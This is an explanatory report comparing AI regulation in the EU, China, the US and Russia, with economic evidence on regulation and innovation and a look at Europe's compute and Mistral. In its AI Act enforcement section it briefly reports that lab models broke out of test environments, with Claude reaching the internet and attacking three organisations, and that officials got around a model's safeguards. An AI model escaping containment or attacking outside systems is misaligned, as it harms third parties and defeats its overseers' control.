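Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The digital omnibus, a law amending the act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before those duties were due to start.

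| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and on AI systems for making child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
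| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the extra time for marking content does not apply to the Act's other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The imaginary chatbot is new, so its developer would have to mark its output from the first day.

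The AI Act's stated aim is to promote trustworthy AI in a single European market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, lawmakers justified the omnibus by saying that the technical standards companies needed to follow were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus also enlarged the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The omnibus therefore delays requirements for companies that sell or use high-risk systems, but hardly loosens regulation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

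### The first case under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order changes and restrict sales. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million.

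The Commission may soon use these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into both companies. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

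It isn't clear whether the Act covers the two incidents. One article exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents took place during tests. But another article requires makers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Much may depend on whether the models were already on sale in Europe. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act is weakest before release, when the most capable models are still inside the laboratories.

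### China

Of the four powers, only China in effect requires companies to get approval before releasing certain generative AI services. Since August 2023, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required a security assessment and registration for any generative AI service that the Chinese public can use and that could influence public opinion. Officials test the service themselves and can reject it.

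The rules apply regardless of a model's size. Even a modest chatbot needs registration if the public can use it, but a huge model that a company uses only for its own research is exempt. A European or Californian regulator would worry most about the huge model.

A 2024 Chinese technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that undermines state power or the socialist system and including discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of personal rights. Developers must test their model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every political topic.

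After release, the company is legally responsible for what the chatbot writes, as a publisher would be. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, adjust the model and report the matter. Since September 2025, the company has also had to put visible labels on much AI-generated material and hidden labels in the file data. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels.

These rules are strict, but the government has softened them to spare the industry. The first draft, from April 2023, required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no language model can guarantee. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempts models that the public can't use. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services, so registration is a requirement that many Chinese companies can meet. But the American companies OpenAI, Google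 and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.

China's stated principle is to give equal weight to development and security. It has no general AI law like the EU's. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a single article on AI, which provides for better risk monitoring and support for research and computing infrastructure. The government seems to prefer narrow rules that it can revise quickly.

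### The United States

No federal law requires the imaginary company to test, register or announce its model. General laws against fraud, hacking and unsafe products still apply. Federal agencies may buy a language model only if it meets the government's standard of ideological neutrality, but this content rule doesn't apply to sales to anyone else.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, says that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It sets up a voluntary procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted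 partners. The order states that nothing in this procedure authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

The Trump administration finished the details of its framework for testing AI models in August, but an official would not describe them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they were still unpublished in September, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the procedure is.

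Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, accept outside audits and have an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

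Yet the US government forced a leading model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the executive order. Within days the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both, after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The directive covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

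The European Commission has not yet taken comparable action under the AI Act. The US government used export-control powers, which let it act much faster than a European investigation would allow and with far less public explanation. American developers therefore have few duties set out in advance, but the government can stop a release within days.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

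The binding American rules for frontier models come from the states, chiefly California. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

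The hypothetical model uses a fifth of the training operations that would bring it under the Californian law, so the company has no obligations under that law. Most of the Claude models of 2026 are also below the threshold, if Anthropic counts operations as the law does, including those used in later training. Anthropic publishes long reports on them anyway, but the law would not require a less careful developer with equally efficient methods to do so.

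The Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override state laws such as Colorado's wherever they conflict. None of these is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as arguing that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law.

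Federal pressure may still have worked in Colorado, whose 2024 law was the American law most like the EU's high-risk rules. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. But businesses had objected to the original law long before the lawsuits, and their opposition may have mattered more. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months after the president's order, other states were still passing AI laws despite his warning.

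Congress could settle the matter. In June a Republican and a Democrat published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would give larger developers more duties, including risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In exchange, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in those areas.

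The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants it to set only a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in force. Companies would then lose much of the benefit they hoped for, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the export-control bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it, and the next House will have a Democratic majority.

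### Russia

In Russia the company could put its model online without telling any AI regulator. Selling it there would be harder because American and European sanctions restrict such sales. Russia's national AI strategy, which President Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, aims at prosperity, national security and a leading position in the world. It places more obligations on ministries than on developers. The main Russian companies signed a voluntary code of ethics in 2021.

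Russia's most distinctive regulatory tool is the experimental legal regime. Under a law in force since 2021, the government can exempt a named project from specific rules for a few years and then decide whether to change those rules for everyone. Driverless lorries on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg operate under such an exemption. Since 2024, companies that use AI in these trials have had to insure against harm the AI might cause.

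Russia has no general AI law in force. In March 2026 the digital ministry published a draft that would require labels on AI-generated content and let the government restrict foreign models. Most of it would apply from September 2027. Russia's laws on extremism and on "false information" about the armed forces already limit what chatbots can say, and they are far stricter than any AI rules it has adopted or drafted. The operator of a chatbot that criticised the war in Ukraine could face serious penalties under them.

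### Strict about different things

| | European Union | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before public release | No, but notice to the Commission above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, in effect | No | No |
| Compulsory safety work | Tests and risk reduction above 10²⁵ operations | Tests, mostly of content | Published risk plans in some states above 10²⁶ operations | None |
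| Political content | Few rules specific to AI | Strict, with required test scores | Only for sales to the government | Strict, under general censorship laws |
| Main sanction for developers | Up to 3% of turnover, or a ban on sales | Suspension of the service | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Penalties under general laws |
| Export limits on AI technology | Chipmaking machines | Minerals for chips | Chips, and in June 2026 two models | Of little importance |

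The four powers in this table cannot be ranked on a single scale from loose to strict. China checks a chatbot's politics more closely than the EU checks anything before release, but it also funds much of the industry's growth. The United States places few restrictions on its developers at home, yet it tells companies in Malaysia which customers their data centres may serve. The imaginary company would face the strictest rules before release in China and the most detailed duties on dangerous abilities in the EU.

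The thresholds also differ for no obvious reason. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk under EU law but falls below California's threshold. Because a given ability takes less computation every year, more of the models that lawmakers meant to cover will fall below both thresholds unless they are revised. The European Commission can already designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. China's test, which is whether the public can use a service, avoids this problem but does not cover dangers inside the laboratory.

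On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a suitable forum because the United States, China, Russia and the EU are all members. But the Trump administration has rejected international control of AI, and in 2025 China proposed its own world AI organisation, based in Shanghai. Incident reports may be the easiest part to agree on, since the EU, China and California already require them in some form. Independent checks would be harder, because each government would have to let outsiders examine models it regards as a military asset.

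## What natural experiments and surveys show about regulation and speed

Europe has stricter AI rules and weaker models than the United States, but the rules may not be the reason. Europe also has less capital, and it had few large technology companies long before it regulated AI. To separate such causes, economists look for natural experiments, in which a rule applies to some companies but not to similar ones. The AI Act is too new to have produced many of these, so the best evidence comes from older laws.

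### Apps, investment and data after the GDPR

The closest precedent for the AI Act is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Both laws bind foreign companies that serve Europeans and allow fines based on worldwide turnover.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages new apps also keeps out some that would have succeeded.

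These estimates are probably too high. The GDPR covers any app with European users, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and that other changes may explain the exits better. The same study's survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not include developers who had given up entirely.

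Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR, the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, and by about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so temporary uncertainty may explain some of it. The data end too early to show whether investment recovered.

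American investors in particular seem to have pulled back. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also compared industries more dependent on data with less dependent ones. In the more data-dependent European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%. This matters for AI because European start-ups often need American money for their largest rounds.

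In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) studied the GDPR's effects by comparing European companies with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud provider. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 25.7% less data and used 15.4% less computing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22.4%, but total production costs by only 0.6% for software companies and 0.1% for manufacturers, because data is a small part of these companies' costs. They left out multinationals and did not measure any loss of innovation.

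Larger companies and those that do a lot of computing per unit of data had smaller cost increases. Leading AI laboratories are extreme cases of both, so a similar law would probably burden them less than it burdens an ordinary software company.

### French companies just below 50 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to test whether rules discourage companies from inventing things that would make them grow. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When export markets grew for reasons outside the companies' control, companies just below the threshold also responded with less innovation than other companies.

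Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce economy-wide innovation by 5.7%. The loss is confined to incremental patents. A company that expects to cross the threshold anyway has reason to try for a big invention that makes the extra cost worthwhile.

AI laws also contain thresholds, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training. A developer could stop a training run just below the threshold, but a developer that can afford a run of that size can probably afford the paperwork. The French result is more relevant to small companies that sell AI products. They might keep a product out of a high-risk category or decide not to improve it.

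### Converting the estimates into months

None of these studies measured AI progress, but the earlier formula for chip shortages gives an idea of the scale. Suppose strict rules reduced a laboratory's computing power by 26.1%, the same proportion as the fall in venture deals. It would have 73.9% of the computing power it could otherwise have had. With the yearly rates used earlier (sixfold and 4.3-fold), the delay is

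ln(1 / 0.739) / ln(6 × 4.3) ≈ 0.093 years

or about five weeks. A tenfold chip shortage causes a delay of 8.5 months on the same assumptions.

Under the French estimate, a laboratory would improve its methods 5.7% more slowly and fall another three weeks behind each year, unless it could copy what others had discovered.

Because only a few companies build frontier models, these averages could miss the most important effect, which is on Europe's chance of producing a leading laboratory. Suppose that without strict rules Europe would produce an average of one such laboratory per decade, with each start-up having a small, independent chance of becoming one. The chance of getting at least one in a decade would be 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. With 26.1% fewer start-ups, it would be 52%. A five-week delay would matter little, but that 11-point drop could matter a lot. Nobody has measured this kind of effect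 for AI.

### Products that reach Europe late

In June 2026 Apple said it would withhold its new AI version of Siri from iPhones and iPads in the EU, with no release date. Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). It did not give the AI Act as a reason. Apple has an interest in blaming the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to open its devices to competitors.

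Pausing the AI Act would remove only some of the obstacles, because some delays have other legal causes. Meta said in 2024 that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) links late releases of language models to privacy law. In health care, ICT&Health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* names OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, as one of the first casualties of the European rules.

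A product can launch late in Europe without being developed more slowly. Apple can keep improving Siri with American users while Europeans wait. The AI Act's research exemption also lets a European laboratory develop a model before meeting the conditions for selling it. But if its home market is hard to enter, the laboratory loses revenue and feedback, which hurts it more than a similar delay hurts Apple.

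The timing is also evidence against blaming the AI Act for Europe's weak position in frontier models. Mistral's Medium 3 was about ten months behind the leading model in May 2025, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until that August. Investors may have reacted before the duties began, though. After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, deals in consumer-facing companies fell significantly before the law applied.

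Privacy law can affect development more directly because it restricts training data. In 2024, Meta paused plans to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator objected, then went ahead in 2025. The delay affected its models' knowledge of European languages and culture more than their general ability, because most training text comes from elsewhere.

Losing access to AI can also hurt the companies that use it. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later. The economists Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin, Yibin Liu and Zhenghui Ni compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Losing ChatGPT for four weeks can hardly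 have cost a company that much, so investors may have feared further restrictions.

### What compliance costs

송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives €29,300 a year as the estimated cost of complying with the AI Act for each high-risk system. This is very close to what researchers calculated for the European Commission in 2021. They assumed that the company wasn't already doing any of the required work and that the system cost €170,000 to develop, so compliance would add about 17% to that cost. A bank that already tests and documents its software would pay less, while a start-up without a quality management system would pay much more, because the researchers estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

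The total also depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission assumed 5% to 15%. Whittaker reports in *EU AI Act* that a survey of more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms about the draft law put the share at 33% or more. Half of the start-ups expected the law to slow innovation, and 16% said they would consider stopping their AI work or moving it abroad. These were predictions about a draft, and people who say they would consider moving often stay.

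Compliance probably costs frontier developers little compared with their other spending. If a developer needed 20 extra employees at €200,000 each to meet the duties for general-purpose models, it would spend €4 million a year. The final training run of a model like Kimi K3 would cost about $31 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the whole programme at least five times that, so compliance would add about 3%. The staffing number is invented, but it would have to be several times higher for compliance to rival the cost of chips.

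Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites a study of 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the GDPR. Small technology companies lost more, while large IT providers had no significant decline. Strict rules could therefore strengthen the American companies that Europe wants to compete with.

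### Delays that start-ups report

In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply.

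The United States has no law like the AI Act, so the American answers provide a baseline. If the two groups are otherwise similar, the stricter European rules account for only about 16 points of the 60%. The survey also does not distinguish a week's delay from a year's. The App Association campaigns for lighter rules, and its members know which answers support that campaign.

### How investors and inventors reacted to the AI Act

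*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, reports that companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster AI hiring earned higher stock returns than others around the time the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience. This suggests that investors did not expect the Act to cripple European AI.

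The economists attribute this to experience with European rules, which becomes an asset when the rules get stricter. This helps the companies that have it but may hurt innovation, since some of the gain may come from keeping inexperienced competitors out. Share prices also don't reflect start-ups that were never founded.

Foreign companies also bear some of the burden. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed disclosures from 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). Citing the Act doesn't prove that a company complies with it, but the figure suggests that companies can't escape the Act by moving their head office abroad.

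Patent applications show no sign of a slowdown so far. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared applications to the European Patent Office in the main fields of AI. In 2021, applications from the EU were 98% above their average for the previous five years, compared with 79% for the United States. When they compared the EU with a weighted average of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.58). But they had only one year of data after the AI Act was proposed, and no company had to follow it yet, so the result can't rule out harm from duties that began four years later.

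### China's registration and American state laws

There is no comparable study of China's registration system because, like the American chip rules of 2022, it applied to the whole country at once. Individual cases suggest a delay of months before public release. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after receiving approval. Apple's new Siri is late in China as well as in Europe (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*).

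Baidu could keep training its model while it waited. China's laboratories have since come within months of the American frontier despite the registration requirement. Perhaps they would have come closer without it, but registration doesn't prevent a country from building strong models.

American state laws offer even less to study. Colorado replaced its strict law before it took effect, and California's has applied only since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new frontier models in California since then, so the law is unlikely to have caused a large delay. The clearest regulatory interruption in the United States was the federal action in June that stopped sales of Claude Fable 5, which was already finished. Anthropic still released a stronger version later in the year.

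### Draghi's diagnosis and Bradford's reply

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report on European competitiveness for the European Commission in 2024. He named regulation as one of the main causes of Europe's gap with the United States, arguing that compliance diverts money from research to documentation. In September 2025 he called for a pause of the AI Act until its risks were clearer.

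The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), argues that other handicaps explain more of Europe's technology gap with the United States than regulation does. European start-ups have less access to capital and face 27 national markets. Harsh bankruptcy laws make founders afraid to fail, and Europe attracts too few skilled immigrants. If Bradford is right, repealing the AI Act would leave most of the gap in place.

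Tomić and Dragičević tested the disagreement with data from 33 countries for 2005 to 2023. They asked which factors account for the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy:

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% |
| Less public research spending | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
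| Less integrated markets | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7% |

The factors overlap, so their shares of the gap add up to 155%. The last share comes from an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers matters such as barriers to entry but includes little on privacy or AI. Regulation could also have contributed to the shortage of high-tech industries. The table supports Bradford, but less strongly than the 2% figure suggests.

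History also supports Bradford, since Google, Amazon and Facebook all grew large in the United States well before the GDPR, and Europe produced no equivalent in those years. But Draghi also complains about fragmented markets and scarce capital, so the two mostly disagree about how much each cause matters. Bradford's case is stronger for frontier models, where chips and capital are the largest costs, while Draghi's applies better to small companies that sell AI to hospitals or employers. Bradford's list also includes bankruptcy law, a kind of regulation that Europe could loosen.

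### Whether rules increase trust and adoption

Supporters of regulation argue that it can speed up the use of AI, because a hospital is more willing to buy a system that somebody has checked. Common standards could also let a company sell one product across the EU instead of adapting it to 27 sets of rules. The economist Michael Porter made a more general version of this argument in the 1990s, proposing that good environmental rules stimulate enough innovation to offset some or all of their cost.

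The GDPR provides some support. European patent applications in privacy technology grew by 23% after the law, while American ones grew by 47%. But when Tomić and Dragičević counted only patents with international teams or owners, which is only a rough sign of quality, European applications grew by 71% and American ones by 44%. Companies may have dropped minor inventions and kept the valuable ones. The comparison doesn't measure whether customers trusted the products more.

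Public opinion lends little support to the argument that strict rules build trust in AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. China and the Netherlands both have strict rules, so strictness alone evidently doesn't produce confidence. Rules may matter more to businesses, which worry about who is liable when a system fails, but this hasn't been measured well.

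How predictable rules are may matter more for innovation than how strict they are. Brookings argues that uncertainty holds innovation back more than the rules themselves do, and the partial recovery of venture deals six months after the GDPR fits this explanation. By that reasoning, repeated changes to the AI Act hinder innovation even when they make the law milder.

### Competition as a reason to loosen rules

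Regulation may slow companies down, but competition also affects how much governments regulate. A government that fears losing the AI race has a reason to relax its rules, and if its rivals do the same, they could all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. The White House cites the need to stay ahead to justify its attack on state AI laws. China dropped its demand that chatbots always tell the truth, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems after a long debate about competitiveness.

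The EU also faces pressure from Washington. In July 2026 President Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU for "robbing" American technology companies, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*. European lawmakers had already agreed to the postponement, so the investigation can't explain it. Although the investigation concerned competition law, it could make the lawmakers more cautious about enforcing the AI Act against American companies.

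Competition probably made the postponement more acceptable, but the EU might have needed it anyway, because companies would have had to follow rules that nobody had fully explained. The technical standards were unfinished, and the law firm King & Spalding points out that the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on high-risk systems.

*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), by the Spanish think tank Funcas, argues that Europe will gain little from postponing strict rules it has already announced, because the delay damages the EU's credibility as a regulator and European companies still lack the scale and capital of their American and Chinese rivals.

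While negotiating the postponement, the Council and the European Parliament restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop and added the ban on AI-made intimate images of people who had not consented, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. They loosened rules that companies found expensive, but the ban they added has obvious public support and little effect on the race for better models.

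## Europe and Russia compared

Europe and Russia are nearly opposite cases, although comparing whole countries is cruder than comparing companies. Europe has open access to chips and strict AI rules, while Russia has almost no legal access to chips and light AI rules. Neither has a domestically owned developer at the frontier of AI.

### Europe's chips and who runs them

Good counts of the AI chips in Europe are rare, but the EU's plan for up to seven very large data centres, or "gigafactories", gives a rough upper limit. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, reports that each would hold at least 100,000 advanced chips and that together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power. If so, the EU now has fewer than about 700,000 chips of that class. That is at most 1.75 million H100-equivalents, if each chip counts as 2.5, the figure for Nvidia's Blackwells.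 The American total is eight times as large. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China is about the same as the EU's upper limit, even though Europe is allowed to buy far more chips than China.

Public supercomputers make Europe look stronger in AI computing than it is. JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, ranks among the ten most powerful in the world, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU. A second European machine of its class is due in 2027. But the ranking covers only machines whose owners submit results, and the big American AI companies mostly don't. JUPITER also has to serve climate scientists and physicists.

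Much of Europe's commercial computing belongs to American companies. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. New data centres tend to strengthen this pattern. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the European Commission's impact assessment found that data-centre builders often lease space to the same three companies because a long contract with a huge customer pays back the investment sooner.

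American law applies to these companies wherever their servers are. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French customers' data would never reach the US authorities. A year later, Washington briefly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, which showed that Europe's access to AI, though open, depends partly on Washington's decisions.

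### Mistral's money

Europe's strongest example is Mistral, a French AI developer. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $20 million to more than $400 million in the year to February 2026, according to Sharecast News (2026). It aims to reach $1 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. American AI companies received $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, equivalent to Mistral's round every four or five days. Across all industries, Draghi's report put the EU's share of global venture capital fundraising at 5%, against 52% for the United States and 40% for China.

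Much of Mistral's money comes from abroad. Samsung led the September round, and Nvidia and several American venture firms took part. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round. European public money is therefore going into a frontier developer on a larger scale than it did a few years ago.

### Mistral's chips and electricity

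Mistral used to rent most of its computing power and is now building its own. Seven banks lent it $830 million to install and run 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips near Paris, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised them. That is about $60,000 per chip. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the chips are equivalent to about 34,500 H100s, more than the 20,000 that DeepSeek's founder reportedly said his company had. The site has 44 megawatts of power, according to TechCentral.ie, about a twentieth as much as Colossus 2 in the United States.

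Draghi's report found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Suppose the difference is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running the site near Paris at full power all year would then cost an extra

44,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $31 million

Over five years that comes to $154 million, or a little under a fifth of the bank loan. This is a handicap, especially for a company that sells answers by the token, but power prices can't explain an eightfold gap in chips. Mistral also avoids some of the cost by building in France and Sweden, where nuclear and hydroelectric plants keep prices below Germany's.

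Mistral wants 200 megawatts of computing capacity across Europe by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030. To help pay for the gigawatt, it sells the computing power in advance. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* describes "European Compute Units", which customers can exchange for several years of computing once the data centres exist. According to Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026), almost none of the gigawatt exists yet, and customers commit for about five years with no early exit. The first five customers include ASML, a large shareholder in Mistral, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution, so their orders are weak evidence of what ordinary businesses want.

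### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's latest large model, Large 4, suggests that Europe's position has improved since 2025, when Mistral's Medium 3 was about ten months behind the leader. Large 4 has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 9,500 H100s, close to the effective size of the Chinese cluster on which Meituan trained LongCat. If Mistral used as much text as Meituan, 35 trillion tokens, training took about 10²⁵ operations, which the cluster could do in a month.

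Mistral's published comparisons, some of which use Artificial Analysis's scores, put Large 4 near the best Chinese open-weight models and behind the leading American ones. Mistral released the weights at the end of October (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*), so anyone can check the comparisons. If they hold up, a European company under the AI Act has reached about the same level as Chinese companies under export controls, with a similar number of chips.

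Computing power could explain that, but so could money, since Mistral buys as many chips as it can finance. Mistral's platform now also offers a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so European customers evidently want the choice.

### The gigafactories so far

The EU intends the gigafactories to ease its shortage of chips. The Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. The planned investment is about €30 billion, with €10 billion to come from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. According to Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, the sites are due to start operating in mid-2028.

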